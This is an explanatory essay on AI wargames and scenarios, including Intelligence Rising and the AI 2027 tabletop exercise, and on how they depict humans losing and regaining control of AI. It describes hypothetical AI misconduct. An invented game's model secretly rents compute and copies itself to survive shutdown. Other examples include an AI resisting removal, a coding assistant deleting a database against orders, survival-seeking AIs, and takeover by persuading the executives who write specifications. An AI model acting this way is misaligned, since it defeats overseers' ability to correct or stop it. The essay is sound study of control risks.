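# How AI wargames and scenarios depict the loss and recovery of human control

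## What these exercises are and what they mean by control

People use AI wargames and scenarios to explore how advanced artificial intelligence might develop, and in particular how people might keep, lose or regain the power to steer it. In a wargame or tabletop exercise, participants take on roles (a president, the head of an AI company, sometimes an AI system) and respond to a situation that changes as they act. In a narrative scenario, an author writes such a course of events as a dated story. Researchers use both because most of the situations that worry them have not happened, so there is little record to study. Well-known examples are Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about states and companies competing to build powerful AI, and AI 2027, a story published in 2025 that splits into two endings. RAND, an American policy research organisation, reports on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*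 that it has run hundreds of crisis simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual tasks.

### Exercises, wargames and stories

Writers use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation, usually in two or more turns. In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. Many AI exercises are both, and some writers do not separate the two. For example, Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, count any reality-based decision-making game with at least one human player as a wargame, even if it has no adversary or connection to war.

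Hogan and Brennen focus more on how people play. In what they call a quantitative game, each player picks from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine the consequences. In a qualitative game, players describe in their own words what they would do, anything possible in real life is a valid move, and a moderator works out what follows. Exercises about losing control of AI tend to be qualitative, because nobody has tested rules for how a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would behave.

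A narrative scenario has no live players. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods, distinguishes a story's passive readers from the participants in a role play, who help make the story. This difference matters a great deal for control because a story's writer decides whether officials obey the president and whether the shutdown works. The writer can also choose the branch point, the moment when one decision leads to different endings. In a game, the players make the decisions and somebody else determines what those decisions achieve.

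### How a game runs

In an invented example of such an exercise, four people sit round a table. They play the chief executive of an AI company, its head of security, the national security adviser of the country where it is based, and the company's newest AI model. The facilitator, who runs the game, tells them that it is March and that an engineer has noticed that the model has been renting computing power from an outside firm for six weeks with money nobody approved. The players talk for twenty minutes and then state their moves. The chief executive orders the model shut down, and the adviser asks for a briefing. The person playing the model tells the facilitator in a private note that the model has already started copies of itself on the rented machines.

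The facilitator now decides what happens. She judges that the shutdown works inside the company and that the security team has one chance in three of finding the copies. She rolls a die, needing a five or a six, and gets a four. The second turn begins in June, with the model off and the company back at work. Only she and the AI player know that the copies are running.

Her decision was an act of adjudication, and it did more to determine who had control than anything the players did. Another facilitator might have assumed that switching off a model switches off every copy, and the humans would have won in the first turn with the same moves. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) acknowledge that the results of their early, unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, because the facilitator decided the outcome of actions,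 sometimes with the help of a random number generator. They tried to offset this by keeping up with research and by ending each game with a debrief, in which the facilitator revealed hidden facts and players could dispute how actions had turned out.

Adjudicators also have to supply events that no player ordered, such as a riot or an accident. Wargamers call these events "nature". They matter a good deal in a game about AI because they may include the AI system's own behaviour. If nobody plays the AI, everything it does comes from the facilitator or the written scenario.

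The role descriptions given to players also affect the outcome. Hogan and Brennen had language models play the leaders of two invented countries in a crisis, with another model as moderator. They ran the same single-move game 20 times for each pairing of instructions. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run of 20 when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, in 4 when one of them was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. Hogan and Brennen advise against taking the raw frequencies seriously, and language models may not act as officials would. But the opening crisis was the same in every run, so changing a few lines of the leaders' instructions was enough to make a mostly peaceful game mostly violent.

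### Games that teach and games that answer a question

Organisers may run a game to teach the players, to learn something themselves, or both. Avin and colleagues, for example, wanted their role play both to train people and to explore possible futures. The two purposes place different demands on the design.

In 2020, the RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels proposed four types of games meant to inform policy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper that draws on games of Intelligence Rising, summarises them. The questions below are illustrations.

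| Type | What the organisers want | A question about AI control that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Experts' mental models of a problem and how it may evolve | Who would have to agree before a company could switch off its main model? |
| Alternative conditions | A comparison of decisions under different circumstances | Do players order a shutdown later if a rival country is close behind? |
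| Innovation | Options that break with current policy | What can a government do if shutdown no longer works? |
| Evaluation | A judgement of players' actions against a standard | Do staff who follow the emergency plan stop the model in time? |

Hogan and Brennen describe a scheme with the same four names, based on whether the organisers want to understand a problem or address it and whether research on it is early or mature. Research on losing control of AI is early, so we would expect most of the games to be system exploration with some innovation. RAND's exercises fit this pattern. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) set out to learn which issues players struggle to make sense of, which capabilities they wish they had and which response plans they would want ready. An alternative conditions game is more demanding because the organisers have to run it several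 times and change one thing between runs. A single session cannot show that rivalry generally delays shutdown, even if it did in that session.

Teaching games carry a different risk. Bartels, writing about military education, notes that in a very simple game students make decisions in a world the instructor designed entirely, so they mostly absorb what the instructor already believes. Open role plays let experienced players teach each other, but they are harder to monitor, and players may come away with deeply ingrained wrong lessons. Bartels therefore wants a discussion afterwards to correct them. That is easier for a historical battle than for an AI takeover, where the instructor does not know the right answer either. It seems right to start from the modest view in Schwabe (1994), *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, that a good game increases understanding but is not a method for finding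 solutions.

### Where the methods come from

Written scenarios of this kind owe much to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, who used them to make readers think step by step about how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. In the same decade, two RAND divisions, one of mathematicians and one of social scientists, built competing versions of a Cold War Game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians' version failed because they could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers for game theory, while universities and the State Department adopted the social scientists' version.

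The "Day After" format came later. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to explore the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War, with more than 200 participants from the Washington policy world. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the American president and wrote the president a memo at each step. They first dealt with the day of a crisis, then with the day after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and finally went back to the day before, months or years earlier, to ask which policies might have prevented it. Millot and colleagues had considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power. They rejected it because each run might unfold differently, which would make the participants' strategies hard to compare, and because running the game would distract the researchers from watching. The format they chose therefore has no live opponent.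 RAND's AGI exercises are patterned on it, and the opponent that nobody plays in them may be the AI.

People who run AI wargames usually cite a 1996 essay by Edward Parson on when role play is worth using. Avin and colleagues list his conditions: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the available options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. They add two from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes are likely and that the decision makers are in conflict. A struggle over control of advanced AI meets all five conditions, which makes role play suitable but doesn't show that its results are accurate. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which groups acting out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other party's place, but those predictions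 could be checked against what actually happened.

### What counts as control, and as losing it

Human control here means people's ability to change, correct or stop what AI systems do, and to make those interventions last. The chief executive in the invented game lacked control in this sense, because staff switched the model off as ordered but the order had no lasting effect.

Official definitions mostly describe the loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, by a large international group of experts, has a stricter definition, requiring that AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate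 the difference with a coding assistant that recently wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such mishaps, since the Code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole European market.

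"Loss" is more useful in its stricter sense, a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and recovery is impossible or very costly. Even with that definition, people in a crisis may not agree on when they have reached it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It is therefore realistic for players to argue over whether they are facing a fault or a takeover.

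Stix and colleagues distinguish degrees of lost control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They then ranked the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here. None of the 12 scenarios does, and Stix and colleagues do not treat deviation as loss of control proper.
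- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

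Recovery is possible, then, in everything short of strict loss, but "recovery" here means stopping further harm. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down.

The scheme is poorly suited to measuring loss of control itself. Stix and colleagues used economic damage to measure severity and, lacking a better measure, used the same figure for persistence. A permanent loss of control that does little economic damage cannot show up on such a chart. Suppose AI systems ran the economy well, everyone grew richer, and no person or government could any longer alter what the systems did. Human control would be gone by the definition above, but there would be no economic damage to measure. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave human disempowerment out of their scope as too uncertain, which excludes several of the best-known scenarios.

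### How fast, and to whom

That prosperous world would probably come about through gradual loss of control, in which people hand over tasks and decisions for years and no single event marks the change. Sudden loss takes hours to months and results from an identifiable event or decision, such as an escape or a coup. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can be gradual, and that it may be hard to pinpoint when it happens, especially in advance.

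The format of an exercise limits which kinds of loss of control it can show. The RAND scenario that Smith and colleagues describe has two turns about a week apart in game time, and players finish in two hours, which leaves little room for a slow surrender of authority. Avin and colleagues used four to eight turns of a year or two each. That is long enough to show gradual loss, though players with dramatic powers and little time may not choose to depict it. If games show sudden loss more often than gradual loss, limited time is part of the reason.

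The phrase "outside of anyone's control" excludes a case that most people would dread almost as much as losing control to AI, in which a small group in a company or government uses obedient AI systems to shut everyone else out. Somebody can still direct, modify and switch off the AI, so a game that records only whether "humans" kept control will count this coup as a success. For the rest of humanity, the result may look much like a takeover by machines and may be as hard to undo. Better methods for making AI do as its operators wish would help against a misaligned system, whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intended, but not against operators who intend a coup.

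Four questions make it possible to compare games and stories that otherwise have little in common:

1. Who can still change what the AI systems do?
2. Do they know it?
3. What moves control from one party to another?
4. Can it be recovered?

At the start of June in the invented game, the chief executive can direct whatever runs in the company's own data centre and believes that nothing is running elsewhere. Copies of the model are running on rented machines, and the outside firm that owns those machines could cut their power but doesn't know it has a reason to. The company lost control weeks before the first turn, when the model began renting computers and nobody checked the bill. Whether the company can regain control depends on someone telling that firm while the copies are still on its machines.

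## How a game's rules represent control: Intelligence Rising

In the invented game, the facilitator improvised the odds of finding the copied model. Intelligence Rising has written rules for many such decisions, so readers can check what kinds of control a player can win or lose. Teams play governments and companies racing to build "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and nobody plays the AI. The teams gain and lose power over each other every turn, but dice rolls at the very end usually determine whether the AI they build is safe.

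### From free role play to rules

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, got the idea for *Intelligence Rising* in 2017 from a three-person role play in Oxford that did not end well, according to the centre's page on the game. After two years of free-form games, Avin and colleagues turned the idea into a structured tabletop game at a design workshop in 2019, then moved it online in 2020 because of the pandemic. Most of the published evidence comes from games played under the online rules, which the team later also used in person.

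The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has looked after the game since 2022. It has since worked on other subjects too. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) lists a June session in which the charity, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency were to present Science 2030, a simulation about AI in scientific research.

### What a team can do in a turn

The four teams in the standard game play the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck that introduces players to the rules, allows for four to six turns of about half an hour each. Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI* that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game, but that this "just doesn't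 work".

Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or moving troops, and describes them in its own words. It can keep only one of them secret. The designers chose the limit of two to make attention scarce, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI. All teams commit to their actions before they see anyone else's, and the facilitator then resolves them together.

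The team also assigns its researchers, counted in units of "talent", to a technology tree, a chart of possible AI advances in which earlier ones unlock later ones. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level contains two technologies that count as radically transformative. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals as an agent. The other is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a large collection of specialised AI systems with no single agent in charge.

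Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and according to later slides, a five or a six counts as a success. If one success is enough, a team with one unit of talent has a 33% chance, a team with three has 70% and a team with five has 87%. This helps explain why players spend so much effort hiring researchers and poaching them from each other.

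Each team also has a budget and scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, law and events) and cyber power. Advances in AI raise these numbers. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds one unit of talent, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. The AI on these cards belongs to a team and makes it stronger, and no sample card includes a chance that the AI will disobey. The online version has "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI products that players can spend actions to reduce. But the published examples, such as misinformation, are mostly about what people do with AI.

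A team wins by keeping one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if a team develops either one without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero.

### One game from start to finish

Gruetzemacher ran one online game for five people. Two played the American government, and the others played China, Alphabet and Tencent. Three of the five players later published their accounts together with the facilitator's.

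China's player, who had played before, secretly put large resources into cyber power from the first turn, hoping to win without any advanced AI. China already led the United States in cyber power by five points to four. In public, China asked the United States and Alphabet to share their AI know-how. Alphabet put its talent into new technologies and its money into hiring. The United States started with a pledge that everyone would publish their safety research.

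Over the next few turns, which covered six years of game time, the Americans negotiated a much broader agreement to stop most research on more capable AI. The US government would police Alphabet and the Chinese government would police Tencent, so on paper the two governments could stop the AI research of every team in the game. The agreement left out companies that no player controlled, and it had no arbiter. China's player also omitted a line from the final draft that would have reduced China's cyber power by one point, and the American player signed without noticing.

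Then China came close to winning on cyber power. The Americans agreed to let Alphabet break the agreement so that it could work on cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision making, which unlocked AGI. He did it openly because he hadn't understood how secret research worked. The Americans, whose job was to police Alphabet, had already used both of their actions for the turn. One of them realised afterwards that he could have tried to send in the army, but he hadn't thought of it in the two minutes or so he had.

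China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, which left the company with a single unit of talent. The Americans offered to submit to China, but their dice roll failed. They then protected Alphabet while it rolled for AGI, and that roll also failed. An American nuclear strike did not destroy China's cyber network, which was spread across the world, and the Chinese-led coalition gained a decisive advantage. China chose to build CAIS and spent years checking its safety before full deployment. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out to be safe. China used it to secure its rule over the world.

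The power to stop AGI changed hands at least three times in this game. The companies had it at first, then the two governments took it by agreement, then Alphabet took it back with American help, and China took it from Alphabet by force. Players lost it because they missed something or had run out of actions. The AI played no part in these transfers. Its behaviour came up only once, in the roll of the ten-sided die after the contest between the humans was over. If the roll had been bad, everyone would have lost, even though nothing in the earlier turns would have been different.

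### The safety roll

A team that wants to win through AI therefore has to build the technology first and then find out whether it is safe. Players can improve their chances by researching safety technologies on the tree, but they have to decide whether to deploy before they know the result. The facilitator has a lot of discretion in deciding whether an advanced system is safe. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a retrospective study of 43 games they ran, Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox acknowledge that they varied in how they made this decision.

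Several teams often reach the top of the tree in the final turn. Each team then rolls separately, and the game ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of deploying a safe system and the rolls are independent. The chance that every system is safe is then 70% with one team, 49% (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and 34% with three. For three teams to have a 70% chance overall, each would need a chance of about 89%.

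The 70% figure is invented, and the game provides no evidence for any particular number. Avin and colleagues describe an early free-form game whose story ended in 2035 with reports that somebody had built AGI and estimates of its safety ranging from 25% to 75%. The chance that three independent deployments would all be safe is 42% if each has a 75% chance of being safe, and less than 2% if each has a 25% chance.

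These numbers fall so quickly because of two assumptions. The first is that each team's safety roll is independent. If all the teams used the same safety method, and it worked for all of them or none, the chance would stay at 70% however many deployed. Real developers read each other's research and hire each other's staff, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. The second assumption is that one unsafe system is enough to ruin the outcome, whatever the safe ones do. With independent rolls, this means that every additional developer lowers the chance of a safe outcome, however careful it is. Someone who expects well-behaved AI systems to help contain a dangerous one would reject the second assumption, and might even want several developers to succeed.

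The rule also connects the struggle among humans to the risk from AI. The facilitators found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one bloc to lead in AI research and the other in cyber power, which let the second bloc steal the first one's work. If the theft succeeded in the final turn, both sides might deploy, which meant two safety rolls instead of one. The theft moved control from one group of people to another, but it also raised the chance that nobody would end up with control.

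After the safety roll, the game ends with the facilitator's closing story. The standard rules therefore cannot represent what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss, in which people eventually stop the harm. No team gets a turn to notice that its new system is misbehaving and try to switch it off, so players can't show whether they would succeed.

The rules also leave out gradual loss of control, even though a game can cover more than a decade. A government that handed more of its decisions to AI every turn would gain points for better capabilities, but no score would track whether its officials could still take those decisions back. The facilitator could add this to the story, but the rules would give players no reason to worry about it.

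We also can't learn much about who is in control from a successful roll. In the published game, the AI was safe, but the American government had lost nearly all its power. The game ended well if we judge it by whether some humans could direct the AI.

### How three facilitators studied 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. The facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but forms exist for only 17 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators their own old forms to refresh their memory. Each then wrote down what they thought decision-makers need to hear about AI, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the games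 had changed their own views. In a session led by Saeri, they sorted these answers into groups on a virtual board.

The study is therefore a structured record of what three people remember. It mostly gives frequencies in words such as "usually" or "in quite a few games", and it has no table of how each game ended. The three authors acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote the paper, and that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also shared lessons between games, so their reports of the same pattern aren't independent.

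The players were also unusual. Most games had 8 to 12 of them, and in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care a lot about risks from AI. The other clients included university courses, think tanks, four AI companies and two insurers. The list of clients has no category for government departments. When the facilitators describe what governments did in the games, they are therefore mostly describing how people with an interest in AI imagine governments would act.

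### Governments that react late

In most games, the companies moved faster than governments could plan, and government teams dealt with problems caused by the last round of AI products. Some of their players were still working on misinformation or data rules while the companies were automating large numbers of jobs or closing in on radically transformative AI. The facilitators say that this slow policymaking nearly always reduced global stability. In their example, the stability score falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four, about eight years into the story, mainly because of unresolved problems and hostile moves between the United States and China. Everyone loses if the score reaches zero.

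The designers intended some of this, and built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early. The two-action limit also works against governments, as does the American election that the facilitator holds every second turn and decides partly by dice. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Because the rules make governments slow by default, the games can't confirm that real governments would be slow. Still, players seldom escaped the pattern, even after seeing it repeat several times in the same game. According to the facilitators, government teams often struggled to devise inventive or effective regulation.

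Governments also had trouble taking over the most important decision, which was whether to deploy an AI system. American teams often formed partnerships with AI companies towards the end of the game, and in many of these the company kept the final say over deployment while the state provided military protection. Chinese teams found it easier. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company tended to sit together and plan as one team, although nobody had told them to, and the state could nationalise the company.

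Here too the facilitators influenced the result. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators typically required extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. That is a reasonable reading of American politics, but it means that part of the difference between the two countries was built into the adjudication before anyone played. Most players on the Chinese side were from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators saw that many of them were less comfortable in those roles.

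### Why no team waited

In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay at the final decision, but imminent safety concerns did not lead any team in the 43 games to do so. Some groups agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS, but once a team had the technology, it went ahead with deployment.

One would expect these players to be cautious. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, and company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important it was. But the same companies often cut corners at the end. Some put most of their talent into building more capable AI, then rushed to fill gaps in their safety research just before deployment.

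The result is probably more reliable than most of the others in the study, because a team that stopped at the last moment would have been memorable. But it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because the study doesn't report how many teams reached deployment, and a few games ended earlier, when one side won through cyber power. The published game seems to be an exception, since China spent years on safety checks before it fully deployed CAIS, though the facilitators may not have counted that as a delay over imminent concerns. China could wait because it had already beaten everyone who might have deployed first.

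Most teams were not in that position. If a company waited, a rival might deploy in the same turn, and the company would have given up its chance to win without making the world much safer. Waiting could also invite an attack, since in quite a few games the bloc that was behind launched a cyber or military operation to stop the leader from finishing. A real company in a close race might reason the same way, which is why this reading makes the result worrying.

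The rules also give players reasons to go ahead that have no close parallel outside the game, though. A team wins by deploying safe AI and gets nothing if nobody deploys AI. The session is nearly over by then, so a team that waits may never get another turn. The only consequence of a failed roll for the players is a gloomy closing story. One of the American players in the published game wrote that he had come to prefer a victory by anyone to a loss for everyone, but felt he shouldn't act on it because the game was meant to be fun and competitive. He wanted a version that everyone could win together.

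Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. Under the rules in the later slides, a team must assign all of its talent every turn, either to basic research or to new products and capabilities, though it can choose safety research. Here too, some of the apparent drive to build more powerful AI may come from the requirement to put all the talent to work.

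The core rules hardly changed across the 43 games, so their results can't show how much of the pressure on teams came from the race and how much from the scoring. An alternative conditions game, in Bartels's sense, could separate the two. The organisers would give some groups the usual rules and others either a shared victory if the world stays safe or two more turns after the first possible deployment. They would then count how many teams choose to wait under each set of rules.

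## Games in which someone plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, dice determine the AI's behaviour at the very end, after the human teams have finished competing. In the tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published AI 2027, the participant who plays the AI rolls for its goals at the start and hides the result from the other players. The humans then spend several hours relying on a system that may be working against them, and they can lose control in the second round without learning about it until the game is over.

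### How the exercise works

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. A game has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI with superhuman programming skills. China has stolen a copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

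The organisers start there because they see it as the last moment in AI 2027 that comes close to a solid prediction. They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before somebody automates research engineering, and that no AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. Players therefore can't prevent the theft or stop the company from building the system, which rules out some of the simplest ways to stay in control.

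In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one session. A dozen people sat round a conference table, including people playing the American president and the president's chief of staff, and one man playing the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. Adler's character became more capable every round, at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts, and its growing skills included training even more powerful AI systems.

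A later version starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. On its event page for the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists separate roles for a company's leadership and its safety team, and one for the press and public. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. Players are meant to act as their character realistically would, and the page mentions no points or victory conditions. This removes one problem with Intelligence Rising, where a team that declines to deploy its AI gives up its chance to win, though players may still want their own side to come out on top.

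Most games end with somebody developing superintelligence. According to the project, governments sometimes fail to react and leave power to the leading company, and the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have a third world war. The project does not report how often humans kept control. *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), a Win-Win Podcast interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, states in the hosts' introduction that many of the games end with one person taking over the world. In such an ending, a human still directs the AI, but everyone else has lost the power to stop it.

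### What the first roll decides

Adler's dice produced a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Much of the time, an AI like this has no reason to behave differently from a well-meaning one, so watching it do good work would tell the humans very little. The difference matters when somebody tries to switch it off or replace it, which is when the humans most need it to obey.

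In a game from November 2024, by contrast, a roll gave the AIs something close to true morality as their goal. The game was an early version of Kokotajlo's exercise, which two groups ran separately at The Curve, a conference on AI. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI, more or less as its chief executive, Sam Altman. After a die roll made Altman lose a power struggle over a merged American AI project, Mowshowitz continued as Elon Musk.

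The game ended well, which Mowshowitz credits to that roll. OpenAI's leadership had given its safety staff only roughly what they insisted on, because Mowshowitz didn't think the real company would do more. At one point the staff took their worries to the president, whose player was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work. Mowshowitz thinks misaligned AIs, which he considers much more likely in such a scenario, would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

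The humans in this game handed their decisions to the AIs without having to be tricked into it. Mowshowitz argues that an AI only has to look helpful and aligned. Anyone who refuses to delegate expects to lose to a rival who delegates, so everyone delegates unless they can all agree not to. After the game, he thought the pressure to trust the AIs, and to accept total defeat if that trust was misplaced, was even stronger than he had realised.

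If he is right about that pull, we can't learn much from the exercise about the odds of a good outcome. Suppose the designers use a six-sided die, two of whose faces give the AI good goals, and every group of players ends up trusting the AI whatever it wants. At most a third of the games will then end well, simply because of how the designers assigned the faces. The true share would be lower, because people with a well-meaning AI can still ruin things by fighting each other. Mowshowitz made this point too, saying that people have to prioritize not wasting a lucky start as well as rescuing an unlucky one.

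The hidden roll is more useful for testing whether the human players can tell if the AI's goals are good or bad. Organisers could give several groups the same opening, assign the AI good goals in half the games and bad goals in the other half, and compare the human players' decisions. If the players acting as presidents and chief executives made the same decisions in both halves, they would have had no working way of detecting a misaligned AI, regardless of how individual games ended.

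### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Thomas Kwa, who took part in two of the project's games, compared them in 2026. The first resembled Plan A, the project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown. The American administration was much more worried about AI and much more competent than Kwa and the other players expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", China had those qualities instead, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as they thought their real counterparts would. In both games the AI's goals could be aligned, misaligned or a mixture.

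The humans won the first game easily because they succeeded in pausing. The AIs won the second one easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each government could expect if talks failed. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so without a deal it would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would then be left with nothing, so almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future was worth taking. China had a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the second game, it was China that wanted a pause, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about takeover risk. China's lead in safety and its all-out effort to catch up on computing power didn't help either.

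This conclusion rests on only two games, which may have differed in more than which country was cautious, since the dice could have produced quite different AIs. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, especially by pressing for a deal early. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. But the bargaining argument depends on the American lead in computing power and American indifference to the risk more than on how well anyone played. A reader who doubts either of those assumptions has reason to doubt the result.

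The second game also showed how quickly the lead can change. Conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan, the maker of most new chips, even more important. For illustration, if Taiwan's monthly output equalled 3% of all the AI chips in use and an attack destroyed half of those chips, the same output would equal 6% of what remained. Whoever controlled the factories could then rebuild faster than everyone else. Kwa adds that a new kind of AI that needed a new kind of chip could have the same effect.

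### Control lost through advice

In "Optimal China", Kwa describes AIs taking over by persuasion, without needing a dramatic escape. This can happen early in the game, when the AI is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman at it. Once AI systems pass a certain level, everyone with real power has to use them as advisers because their rivals do. The AIs can then turn any conflict between humans to their advantage.

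This can go wrong even with an AI that obeys the rules. AI companies publish specifications, which set out how their models should behave. A model might follow its specification faithfully and let people correct it, but prefer somewhat different rules. If it advises the executives who maintain the document, they might come to share its view on a few disputed points over several months and rewrite the text accordingly. The next model would follow the new text just as faithfully. Nobody would have disobeyed an order, but Kwa argues that an AI that was safe because of its specification would have become dangerous.

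The earlier definition of human control doesn't fit this case well. The executives can still change, correct or stop the AI, and any test would show that the off switch works, but they no longer want to use it. They seem to have lost control if the AI chose its advice to get this result and they would have objected had they known. Otherwise, one could say that they kept control and changed their minds, as people do after taking good advice.

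The American companies in this game tested their models, but mostly for flagrant misbehaviour. Their AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits, so it wouldn't have misbehaved that way anyway. Kwa doesn't think good tests for power-seeking or persuasion exist yet, because realistic test situations are hard to build.

Since following the specification was one of the AIs' goals, the players used OpenAI's real one as a reference. The AIs put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, second. Control of the physical computers, and with it the ability to write that prompt, therefore became important during a power struggle inside one of the companies. AIs with different prompts also often came into conflict. Another participant in the game estimated that the leading company's AIs made up about 20% of all AIs at first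 and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups held roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Ordinary users' AIs could raise the alarm but didn't change the outcome. The AI Futures Project has since written a scenario about rivalry between AIs as well. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives the leading company two competitors only a month behind.

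How much of this could happen outside a game depends partly on how persuasive an AI can become. Mowshowitz argues that the limit must be far above any human's ability. An AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then read every signal its listener gives, rehearse the conversation many times against simulated people and never make a mistake out of anger. The blogger nostalgebraist has doubted that anyone could outdo history's best cult leaders, particularly with people who don't want to join a cult. Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value seen so far. He added that some political and religious leaders have swayed far more people than any cult founder.

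Alexander's examples show that one person can win over millions, but those leaders had years, organisations and favourable events behind them. We can't infer from these examples whether an AI could persuade a particular sceptical official to make a particular decision within a month. Kwa's scenario doesn't require any single conversation to be that persuasive, because its advisers are everywhere and usually worth listening to.

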